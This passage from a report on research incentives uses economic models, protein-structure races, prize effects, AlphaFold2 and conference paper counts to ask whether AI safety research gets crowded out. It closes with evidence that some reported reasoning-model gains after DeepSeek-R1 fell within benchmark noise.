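This is hard to correct with rewards. Bryan and Lemus argue that a good policy would have to account for inventions that people could have made but didn't, whereas patents and prizes depend on actual inventions. In an earlier abstract of their paper, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they warn that such policies may even leave society worse off than doing nothing.

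Researchers may also neglect problems whose solutions will be useful only later. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) uses the example of petrol and electric cars. An inventor could sell an improvement to petrol engines at once, but would have to wait for demand before selling an improvement to electric cars. By then, someone else would probably have developed a better version and taken the profit.

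In Acemoglu's simplest model, a scientist divides one unit of time between a technology in use now and an alternative that may replace it in the next period. The scientist spends too little time on the alternative because someone else may improve on the work before it is used, and the scientist then earns nothing from it even though society still benefits. Suppose the chance of replacement is 1/2, the chance that someone else improves on the work before then is also 1/2, and the chance of success on each technology is the square root of the time spent on it. The scientist will spend about 4% of the time on the alternative, while the best share for society is about 11% if each improvement raises quality by 20%. If a later improvement by someone else is certain, the scientist spends no time on the alternative, and the best share for society rises slightly to 12%.

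Methods for controlling future AI systems resemble the electric car, since they may not be needed until those systems exist. The comparison is imperfect because researchers cite earlier work, so someone who opens up a subject can keep getting credit after others have improved on the original method. Credit that arrives late helps a professor more than a doctoral student who needs a job in two years.

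Acemoglu argues that variety among researchers partly remedies the problem. Some have unusual skills, enjoy an unfashionable subject or expect the alternative to be needed sooner than others do. People who work on safety because they fear what AI could do fit this description.

### Benefits that go to other people

To isolate the effect of crowding, Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that researchers collect the full value of their solutions, or the same fraction of it in every area. This assumption is doubtful in safety research, since a solution such as a reliable test for deception may be worth far more to the public than to its inventor.

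Much other research also benefits people who don't pay for it, so these unpaid benefits put safety at a disadvantage only if its researchers capture a smaller share of the value they create. They probably do in many cases, because a company can sell a more capable model but has more trouble charging for preventing an accident. Training on human ratings is one exception, because it also made chatbots more useful. The theory therefore predicts that safety work with a commercial use will attract more people than equally important work without one.

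To see how this adds to the loss from crowding, suppose that the quiet area in the example with 130 researchers is a safety problem. Its solver still gets a reward of 1, but the solution is worth 4 to society, as much as the solution in the hot area. As before, 110 researchers choose the hot area and 20 choose safety. The best allocation is now 65 in each area, which is worth 9% more than the one they choose, compared with 1.5% more when crowding was the only problem.

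Bryan and colleagues separated the same two effects in the early race for Covid-19 drugs. Using data on projects that firms began in the first half of 2020, they estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines in the best allocation. Most of this gap disappeared when they assumed that firms would receive the full social value of their inventions. Racing explained the rest. These estimates come from a fitted model of drug companies, not an experiment, but they suggest that the value firms don't receive from their inventions can matter more than crowding.

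### When the pool of researchers grows

Hopenhayn and Squintani deliberately assume a fixed number of researchers, so everyone who joins a hot area must leave another one. They note that at the opposite extreme, where any area can draw on an unlimited supply of new people, entry into one area does not affect entry into another. The hot area could then have too many people without any loss to safety work. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect their results to hold between these extremes.

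The number of AI researchers has not stayed constant, since yearly AI publications more than doubled between 2013 and 2024. To show how much this matters in the example, the table compares two cases after a flagship result raises the reward in the hot area from 4 to 9: one where the total number of researchers stays the same and one where it grows.

| | Researchers in total | Reward in hot area | Reward for safety | Researchers on safety | Safety's share |
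|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 130 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 15% |
| After, same pool | 130 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4% |
| After, larger pool | 280 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 7% |
| After, much larger pool | 480 | 9 | 1 | 40 | 8% |
| After, larger pool and higher safety reward | 280 | 9 | 2.25 | 50 | 18% |

If the pool of researchers stays the same size, three quarters of the safety researchers leave. If the pool grows to 280, the number working on safety does not fall, but safety's share is only about half what it was. With 480 researchers, the number on safety doubles, but the share is still lower than at the start. In this example, growth alone cannot restore the share, because the hot area attracts most of the newcomers. The share recovers only if safety becomes more rewarding too. In the last row, safety's reward rises in the same proportion as the hot area's, and both the number and the share are higher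 than at the start.

So a rise in the number or share of safety papers does not refute the theory. The number can rise because the field is growing, and the share can rise because the flagship result, or public concern about it, made safety research more attractive.

The Covid-19 data follow the pattern in the third row. Bryan and colleagues report that vaccines made up 46% of new drug projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 19% afterwards. Firms started vaccine projects at almost the same rate as before, but the share fell because many more firms began working on other drugs. Inexperienced newcomers account for only part of the shift. Among firms with experience of both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, 76% of those that entered before the declaration chose a vaccine, compared with 51% of those that entered later.

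The speed of growth also matters, because training a doctoral student takes years. In the weeks after a flagship result, the supply of experienced researchers and supervisors is therefore close to fixed. The theory would then predict that the number of people working on safety falls at first and recovers as new people arrive. People from other fields can shorten the delay when the new work needs little training, but they may not be ready for the safety problems that others have left.

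AI systems now add to the pool without anyone having to be trained. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 18 November 2026; summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The figure for March was 23%, although researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

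AI agents do not choose their own problems or seek credit, so their direction depends on the people who assign the work and pay for the computing. At list prices, usage by OpenAI's median researcher would cost $2,400 a day, far more than most academics can afford, so this pool of labour is growing fastest inside companies. As OpenAI pointed out in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but someone would have to assign it.

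Computing power may also act as a fixed pool. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models, known as Astra. Over the following week, computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. The computing power quickly moved to its next best use, as researchers do in the theoretical model. If chips limit research more than people do, an experiment in a hot area can displace a safety experiment even when there are enough researchers for both.

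Agents may also make some areas hotter than others. They work best on tasks with a clear goal, and The Rundown AI cautions that gains on such tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Many alignment problems lack the kind of clear goal that improving a test score has. If agents make improving test scores easier, and help less with these alignment problems, the theory predicts that researchers will move towards improving test scores.

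### The missing estimate of safety's value

We can't use any of these models to judge whether too few people work on safety without first deciding how much safety work is worth. In the example with 130 researchers and rewards of 4 and 1, 20 people work on the safety problem whatever solving it is worth to society. The best number is 90 if solving it is worth 16, 40 if it is worth 1, and 20 if it is worth 0.25. At any lower value, 20 people is too many.

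If the solution in the hot area really is worth 9 instead of 4 after a flagship result, and the one to the safety problem is still worth 1, the best number of people on safety falls from 40 to about 28. Some crowding out would then be desirable, though much less than the fall from 20 to 5 that competition produces. But a result that makes AI more capable may also make safety more valuable, and then the best number could rise while the actual number falls.

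Putting a value on safety research requires estimating how likely serious harm is and how much the research would reduce it. People who disagree about those estimates can accept every equation here and still disagree about whether safety is neglected. Comparing safety problems with each other requires less agreement. The models predict that, among problems of similar importance and difficulty, more people will work on those that bring quick credit or improve a product than on those that do neither.

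## Evidence from other sciences on races, prizes and changes of topic

Testing the theory of races requires data on what people were working on before they published. AI researchers leave few such records, but structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, leave very good ones. Most journals require them to upload each finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing. The structure stays secret until the paper appears, or for a year if it never does. When two teams solve the same protein without knowing it, even the losing team leaves a dated record.

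The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have used this archive to study how races affect the quality of research and what researchers lose when a rival beats them.

### Hurried work on promising proteins

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts from a model in which two scientists may work on the structure of the same protein. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project and then how long to work before publishing. Working longer improves the structure but raises the risk that the other scientist publishes first. Each scientist is more likely to start on a promising protein, so each is also more likely to have a rival and has more reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that the most important proteins will get the least careful work.

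To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein had looked by predicting its structure's citations from facts available beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They measured quality with three technical scores, including one for how fine a detail the X-ray data can show. The archive calculates or checks these scores, and they don't depend on how interesting the protein is.

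Hill and Stein studied 16,215 protein structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, comparing proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. About 10% of the promising proteins were in a race, compared with 6% of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the promising structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The timing result is less certain than the quality result because it leaves out the time spent growing protein crystals, often the slowest step. The loss of quality can matter in practice, since by one published threshold about 35% of the structures from these laboratories are too coarse for designing drugs.

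Adjusting for the size of the protein, which is a good guide to difficulty, reduces the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap probably doesn't arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remains between projects led by the same person, so careless scientists being drawn to promising proteins doesn't fully explain it either.

The most informative check uses scientists who care less about being first. From about 2000, governments funded "structural genomics" groups to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and release the results. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If promising proteins were just harder to solve, the quality of the structures should fall equally in both groups as proteins become more promising. It fell by about 0.26 standard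 deviations in the structural genomics groups and 0.65 elsewhere. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. The structural genomics groups also spent more time on promising proteins than on others, while other scientists spent less.

This estimate is reliable only if, in both kinds of laboratory, more promising proteins were harder to work on to the same degree in ways that were not measured. The structural genomics groups worked on smaller and simpler proteins on average. The estimate is too high if they also avoided the hardest of the promising proteins, and too low if they cared somewhat about being first.

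A survey experiment avoids the problem of difficulty. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the information about rivals. Those told that another team was probably doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that no one was. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and competition shortened the planned time in every field. They contacted nearly 100,000 people and received 8,237 replies. The fields did not include computer science.

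Other teams later recovered much of the lost quality. The best version of each protein eventually uploaded closes about three quarters of the gap between the first version and what Hill and Stein estimate a structural genomics group would have produced. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Hill and Stein find between 18,963 and 54,816 such repairs since 1971, depending on what counts as one. At $80,000 to $160,000 each, the repairs cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

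The upper figure seems too high as an estimate of the cost of racing, because it includes every repeated structure and fewer than two in five were an improvement. The lower figure may also be too high, because it assumes that careful first attempts would have made all the repairs unnecessary. On the other hand, neither figure includes the losses from waiting for a better version, which took three years on average to appear.

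Hill and Stein argue that the same thing will happen in another field only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and more time leads to better work. A flagship AI result meets the first condition unusually well because it shows everyone at once which work is promising. The third plausibly holds for AI experiments, since extra weeks allow repeated runs and fairer comparisons. Some early follow-ups to DeepSeek-R1 may have suffered from the lack of these. Poor work is likely to be harder to repair in AI, because AI papers have no equivalent of the public quality scores that show when a protein structure needs redoing. A jump in the number of safety papers after a flagship result could therefore overstate the increase in reliable safety research.

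Structural biologists once had less need to hurry, because when a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it alone to finish. This custom gave the team something close to ownership of an open problem, and Hopenhayn and Squintani blame crowding on the lack of such ownership. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. A similar custom would be even harder to maintain in AI research, which is much larger and has problems with vaguer boundaries.

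### What the losers lose

In the models of Kitcher, Strevens and Bergstrom and colleagues, whoever comes second gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what second place is worth in practice. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects, in which separate teams had uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of the structures became public. Because the losing team had already finished its work, and team experience and prestige did little to predict who would win, comparing winners with losers comes close to isolating the effect of being second.

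The penalty for losing a race is moderate. Losing projects were 2.6% less likely to be published at all and nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the winner got about 56% of the pair's citations. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in a less prominent journal. Scientists on losing teams were also about 6% less likely to be uploading structures five years later, and their later work received 20% fewer citations (34% fewer for novices and 16% fewer for veterans).

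Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists what they thought would happen if a rival beat them to publication. The table compares the beliefs of the 822 respondents with two sets of measurements. Not all respondents answered every question. The survey described a very promising project and a rival paper in *Science*, so the last column uses races that resemble that case.

| | What biologists expected | All races | Races like the one in the survey |
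|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025). The first row overstates the biologists' pessimism, because the archive shows only rivals who solved nearly the same protein at nearly the same time, and the biologists may also have been thinking of papers that overlapped with theirs in other ways. The other two rows are more convincing.

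The measured split helps explain why weaker groups join races they will probably lose. Suppose a team has a one-in-four chance of beating its only rival. If the winner takes all the credit, the team can expect 25% of it on average. With the 56–44 split, it can expect 47%, and with the 71–29 split the biologists imagined, about 40%. Sharing credit mainly helps teams that don't expect to win, so the models' prediction that only the strongest scientists will enter is too strict.

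Credit also depends on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Hill and Stein found little difference in the quality of the structures, so readers and editors probably relied on the laboratory's name. If AI researchers do the same, a university group that publishes just before a famous company may still get less than half the credit.

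AI researchers commonly post papers online as soon as they are written, so they are more likely than structural biologists to discover a rival while they can still change course. Four in five structural biologists told Hill and Stein that they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it, and most losers in the archive were surprised by a rival at the end of their project. The closest parallel to AI is a group of 1,778 projects whose teams had collected their X-ray data but not finished when a rival's structure came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer than those beaten at the end, and they more often added structures and wrote about what the protein does rather than its shape. Their citation penalty was 28%, although this figure excludes teams that gave up before uploading a structure.

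Researchers should find it easier to change the question in AI than in structural biology. A protein has one correct structure, and Hill and Stein suspect that this makes the penalty for finishing second larger than in a field like economics, where two papers on the same question may use different methods and data. A second study of how a language model deceives its users can likewise test another model or another kind of lie. The penalty is therefore probably smaller in much of AI research, but people choose their work based partly on the penalty they expect. Academics who overestimate the penalty for losing to a well-equipped lab may avoid safety problems on which a second team would be useful.

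### How topics grow after a prize

These races show how scientists behave once they have chosen a problem. A study of prizes gives better evidence on whether prominence draws people to a topic. A prize makes a topic more prestigious without making its problems easier or its equipment cheaper, whereas a flagship result can do all three.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had no associated prize but had grown at the same rate on six measures in each of the previous ten years. These measures included papers, citations, new entrants and the number of highly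 cited scientists working on the topic.

The two groups separated within a year of the prize, and the gap kept widening. After ten years, the prizewinning topics differed from their matches as follows:

- They produced 40% more papers and received 33% more citations.
- They had 55% more scientists who had stayed with the topic.
- They attracted 37% more new entrants.
- They had 47% more "stars", meaning scientists among the most cited 5% in their discipline.

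These are averages, and only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with. Growth was larger when the prize rewarded recent work or was specific to one discipline, and prize money made less difference. Flagship results are recent almost by definition, so they resemble the prizes followed by the most growth.

Jin and colleagues don't claim that a prize causes a topic to grow, because a committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly, and matching topics on past growth can't rule that out. They could test one rival explanation, that prizes attract funding and funding attracts people. For 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the number of grants stayed flat after the prize, but the topics still grew. This fits earlier evidence that money alone does little to change what scientists study.

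The 40% figure may also exaggerate how much a topic gains from a prize. Suppose a topic and its match have 100 researchers each, and ten move from the match to the prizewinning topic after the prize. The prizewinning topic is then 22% larger than its match (110 people versus 90), though it grew by only 10%. Jin and colleagues found no unusual growth in the matched topics after the prize, but that does not rule out small losses spread over many of them.

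Crowding out would produce losses like these, but they may be limited because about 46% of the new entrants in the study were publishing for the first time and had no earlier topic to abandon. Some of them might otherwise have started in other topics, so those topics would have lost recruits rather than existing researchers. Similarly, a safety topic could keep all its experienced researchers after a flagship result and still attract fewer students than it otherwise would have.

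The growth after a prize built up over a decade, reaching 17–30% after five years, depending on the measure, whereas ChatGPT redirected some research teams within days. The prize study is therefore more useful as evidence that prominence can attract people than for predicting how many will move or how fast.

### Adopting AI tools

A scientist can be influenced by AI without following any particular result. For example, a chemist who uses a neural network to predict how molecules will react has adopted a tool, but may still be asking the same question as before. A linguist who drops a grammar project to study ChatGPT, by contrast, has followed a result. Both kinds of change can concentrate research, but for different reasons.

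Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the University of Chicago sociologist James Evans, carried out the largest study of tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The group trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, which it did about as well as human experts in most cases. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

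Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may reflect ambition, money or skill. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, so these factors are less likely to explain all of it, though they still could.

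The papers that used AI covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely batches of points were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that used AI also led to 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-up work. The availability of data explained where scientists adopted AI, while funding and the existing popularity of a topic did not. AI methods need large datasets, so scientists who use these methods concentrate on topics where such datasets exist.

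The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Some of the difference may come from shared vocabulary, because two papers that describe neural networks may look similar even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours. The lower spread is still a plausible sign that individual success can conflict with breadth of research, as it does in the theory of hot areas.

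Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because researchers there develop AI methods instead of just applying them. Their numbers therefore don't apply to AI research, but the mechanism might. Safety researchers also need data, and some problems have much more of it than others. Anyone can collect thousands of a chatbot's answers to harmful requests, but nobody has a dataset of AI systems more capable than their overseers. If safety researchers choose problems with plentiful data, they will favour ones like the first, even without a flagship result to attract them.

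### AlphaFold as a natural experiment

AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its genetic sequence, is both a tool and a flagship result. Its predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available in July 2021, "virtually overnight" according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Determining a single structure in the laboratory had often taken months or years. Few AI results have arrived so suddenly in a field with such good records, so its release is the closest thing to an experiment on how a flagship result redirects other scientists.

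Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on two groups of proteins before and after the release of AlphaFold2. Its predictions added little for proteins whose structures were already in the archive and a great deal for those without one. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as general growth in biology. It shows a causal effect if research on the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

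Basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Many of the previously unsolved proteins had been neglected for reasons other than lack of interest. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes, for example, a laboratory studying zebrafish reproduction that had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise for structural work. This broadening of research, which Hill and Stein call a "floodlight" effect, is a clear case of crowding in.

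Structural biologists have continued to solve structures in the laboratory at almost the same rate, even though a program that predicts structures could have made their experiments pointless and sent them to other fields. They seem to use the predictions to help with experiments rather than to replace them. Hill and Stein have also found no sign so far of more early-stage drug development aimed at the newly accessible proteins, although this may come later.

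The 15–40% rise is a relative figure, like the growth of topics after a prize. Part of it could come from scientists leaving proteins that already had structures, in which case total research grew by less. The figure also describes people who use protein structures, rather than AI researchers who began building protein models after seeing AlphaFold2 succeed. A count of those researchers would be a closer parallel to the rush that followed ChatGPT.

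AlphaFold2 may have broadened research, where Hao and colleagues found narrowing, because it supplied the missing data. Scientists who train their own AI models need large datasets, so they favour well-studied subjects. AlphaFold2 provided predictions for proteins that nobody had studied closely, which made research easier, especially on the least-studied proteins.

The effect of a flagship result on safety research may similarly depend on which kinds of work it makes easier. An openly released reasoning model lets many groups easily study its errors at once, but it helps much less with finding out whether a future system would hide its intentions. AlphaFold2 gave biologists answers they could check in the laboratory and use in their next experiment, whereas safety researchers who get a new chatbot to study still have to find the answers themselves.

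## Paper counts: how AI topics moved after major results

AI researchers mostly leave papers, whereas structural biologists also leave dated records of unfinished work. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted by topic the 80,814 main papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. ACL specialises in language processing and CVPR in computer vision, while ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general.

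Khanbayov and Kurban ran each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords through KeyBERT, a program that represents the meaning of text as lists of numbers. It compared candidate phrases with the text as a whole and chose the closest in meaning. Khanbayov and Kurban then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model" using a fixed vocabulary for each conference, and counted the papers on each topic in each year.

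The merging of keywords was incomplete, so the topic ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, in first and second place. The main count avoids this problem by including every paper with a keyword that contains "language model". There were fewer than 340 such papers a year through 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Counting only papers with the plural label gives 1,296 for 2025. The size of the topic therefore depends heavily on its definition, but both counts rise steeply.

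Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, rose just as abruptly. The table compares both topics with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A paper can belong to more than one topic. The shares were calculated for this report from the published counts.

| | Earlier count | Count in 2025 | Growth | Share of all papers |
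|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 340 (2022) | 3,720 | over 10-fold | under 4% to 19% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 2,101 | 16-fold | 1.5% to 11% |
| All papers since 2022 | 8,733 | 19,800 | 2.3-fold | |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 1,202 | 8.7-fold | 5.6% to 6.1% |
| All papers since 2017 | 2,445 | 19,800 | 8.1-fold | |

Khanbayov and Kurban contrast the sudden rise of the first two topics with the smooth growth of reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning grew only slightly faster than the conferences, so its share of papers hardly changed. Its flagship result, AlphaGo, came before these data begin, so the smooth curve doesn't rule out an earlier jump.

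Older language topics did less well. The number of machine translation papers at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while the conference roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2025. Even if ACL had still published 64 translation papers in 2025, their share would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.4%.

### New research or a new name

Some of the jump in language-model papers probably comes from a change of vocabulary. A 2021 paper about BERT was about a language model even if it didn't use the phrase, but after ChatGPT came out, researchers had good reason to use it.

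Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used a method that depends less on particular words. They had a language model read the title and abstract of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences and decide whether each was about large language models. Their counts were:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
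| Papers | 503 | 1,105 | 1,595 | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 |
| Growth on previous year | | 120% | 44% | 27% | 90% | 84% |

By this count, language models were already a large topic before ChatGPT, and the number of papers on them rose by 90% in 2023. In the keyword count, the number nearly tripled. The two counts cover different sets of conferences, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. Growth had been slowing for two years before it picked up again, so the rise after 2022 is hard to explain as a continuation of the earlier trend.

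### Early signs of a surge

If topics surged only because of unexpected flagship results, earlier paper counts would give little warning. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether they do. They flagged a topic as likely to surge if it met four conditions:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the two most recent years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
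- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics at least tripled in any of the next three years. Of the 71 topics they flagged, 19 tripled, a precision of 27%, compared with a 13.5% chance for a topic chosen at random. They flagged 63% of the 30 topics that tripled (the recall).

Many surging topics were small but growing quickly beforehand. However, nearly three quarters of the topics with the same early pattern never tripled, so early growth alone doesn't determine which topics surge. A flagship result may determine whether some of them do, but the test can't show this.

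Tripling is also a fairly low threshold, because the conferences themselves grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. A topic that tripled in that time increased its share of papers by only about a third. The method also missed some older topics that revived, including interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold.

### Where the new authors came from

Whether this growth crowded out other research depends partly on who wrote the new papers. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) searched 418,000 computer science and statistics papers posted between January 2018 and September 2023 on arXiv, a website where researchers can share papers before peer review. They found 16,979 that matched search terms such as "language model", "BERT" and "ChatGPT".

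Half of the first authors in 2023 had never co-authored a paper on language processing, up from 41% in 2022. Among last authors, who are usually the senior researchers, the figure rose from 29% to 39%. So the newcomers included established researchers as well as students.

Movva and colleagues identified 2,746 of these new first authors in 2023. About 57% had already posted papers in another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. The other 43%, nearly 1,200 people, had no earlier paper on the site, so they probably had little established research to abandon. Jin and colleagues found a similar proportion of first-time authors among people who entered prizewinning topics.

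Even the experienced newcomers had not necessarily left their old fields. They tended to write about language models in software engineering, security or the natural sciences, while authors with a background in language processing wrote more about how the models reason and how to evaluate them. A security researcher who tests whether ChatGPT leaks private data has a new subject but is still doing security research. The old field may lose very little work from this kind of move, although Movva and colleagues did not measure which earlier projects people dropped.

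Work on social effects grew especially fast. In arXiv's "Computers and Society" section, the share of papers about language models rose from 0.8% before 2023 to 16% in 2023. Their topics included education, law, ethics and safety. The earlier figure is a five-year average, so the change looks more sudden than it was. The figures also don't show how much of this work was additional, since some authors might otherwise have written about the social effects of another technology.

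Movva and colleagues found that papers on BERT and related methods became a smaller share of language-model research. The total was growing rapidly, so the number of these papers may not have fallen. Many of them had studied what happens inside a model, which outsiders can't do with a closed model like GPT-4. A flagship result can therefore discourage some kinds of research by moving attention to closed models.

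### Which institutions follow the trend

Bergstrom and colleagues predict that the researchers with the most resources will enter a race first. Liang and Yu (2025), in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, found something similar in language-processing papers published between 2010 and 2022. For each topic and year, they divided the topic's share of papers by its share in all earlier years, so a ratio above 1 meant the topic's share had risen. They then estimated how much each institution spent on computing research and classified the top 10% as high-resource.

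Teams that included a high-resource institution were more likely to work on rising topics, such as language models and text generation, while teams without one were more concentrated in declining topics, such as machine translation and grammar correction. The teams without one also became less likely to build on the work of better-resourced teams. In 2010, about 33% of their citations to those teams were for a method, dataset or tool they had used. By 2022 this had fallen to about 26%, according to the fitted trend.

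The measure of resources is weak. Liang and Yu trained a statistical model on US university spending, and it explained only about 41% of the variation in spending among universities outside its training data. The model relied mainly on numbers of papers and citations, so "high-resource" partly means large and well known. Large institutions also publish so much that their choices help determine which topics count as rising. The pattern could therefore reflect leadership by famous groups as well as the cost of hardware.

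These data end in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the pattern of entry seems to have changed afterwards. Movva and colleagues found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta accounted for 13.0% of language-model papers in 2023, down from 19.3% in earlier years. The ten institutions with the largest gains were all universities in Asia, and their combined share rose from 9.1% to 16.4%. This fits the prediction that easier entry brings in groups with fewer resources. But companies may also have published less to protect their secrets, which would have raised the universities' share even without new entrants.

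### Attention across the rest of science

The effect looks smaller outside AI research. In *The dual impact of generative AI on research*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped 24.3 million publications from 26 disciplines into topics and found no significant change in the overall variety of topics between 2020 and 2024. But papers related to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) became significantly more common within the most prominent topics.

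Scientists seem to have brought generative AI into their existing subjects instead of abandoning them, much as the newcomers in Movva's study did. The evidence that the variety of topics stayed the same is tentative, because five years of data can easily miss a gradual change. A broad measure of variety can also stay the same while a small topic loses most of its researchers.

arXiv's records point the same way. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found that papers with no computer science listing increased by about 8% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, close to their long-run rate. In the site's main AI category the rate was 47%. If AI research had drawn large numbers of people away from physics or mathematics, growth there would probably have slowed, unless the remaining researchers had become more productive. Any crowding out by AI topics in these years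 is more likely to have happened within computer science.

### The rush after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 gives a closer view of follow-up work because researchers could build on it directly. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the finished model, an experimental version called R1-Zero and several smaller models trained on R1's answers. It also described the training method, in which a program checks the model's answers to maths and coding problems. But according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek didn't release its training data or full settings, so other researchers knew the method worked but still had to find out how to reproduce it.

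Many groups tried, including some with modest resources. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists early projects such as TinyZero, a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley, and SimpleRL-Reason, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's attempt with small models.

By May there were enough projects for Zhang and colleagues to publish a survey of them. Some groups trained a smaller model to imitate R1's worked solutions, using collections of about a thousand to 1.4 million examples. Others repeated the reinforcement learning. Most concentrated on maths and coding, where answers are easy to check. Many started from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and many took their problems from the same earlier collections.

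Khanbayov and Kurban counted 47 papers with the keyword "reasoning" in 2024 and 216 in 2025. R1 can explain only part of this rise, because papers for ICLR 2025 and CVPR 2025 were due in autumn 2024, before R1's release. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. R1 may have mattered more for the next round of conferences. In *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), PIRA Blog used keywords to count 941 ICLR papers on reasoning or on giving models more computing time to answer. That count comes from a personal blog and uses a broader definition, so it can't be compared with the 216 to measure growth.

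### How much of the progress was real

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of the follow-up models under the same conditions. One popular test, AIME 2024, has 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model's score could vary by several points between runs because models choose their words partly at random. Running the same model on different hardware changed scores by up to 8 points. Researchers who ran a test only once could easily mistake this variation for improvement.

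The smallest of DeepSeek's R1 models solved an average of 28.7% of the AIME 2024 problems over ten runs. A group had trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce three models called Open-RS, which scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Those differences were well within the variation between runs, although the group had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. Some other models improved on AIME 2024 but much less on the 2025 competition, a sign that their developers had tuned them too closely to the older test.

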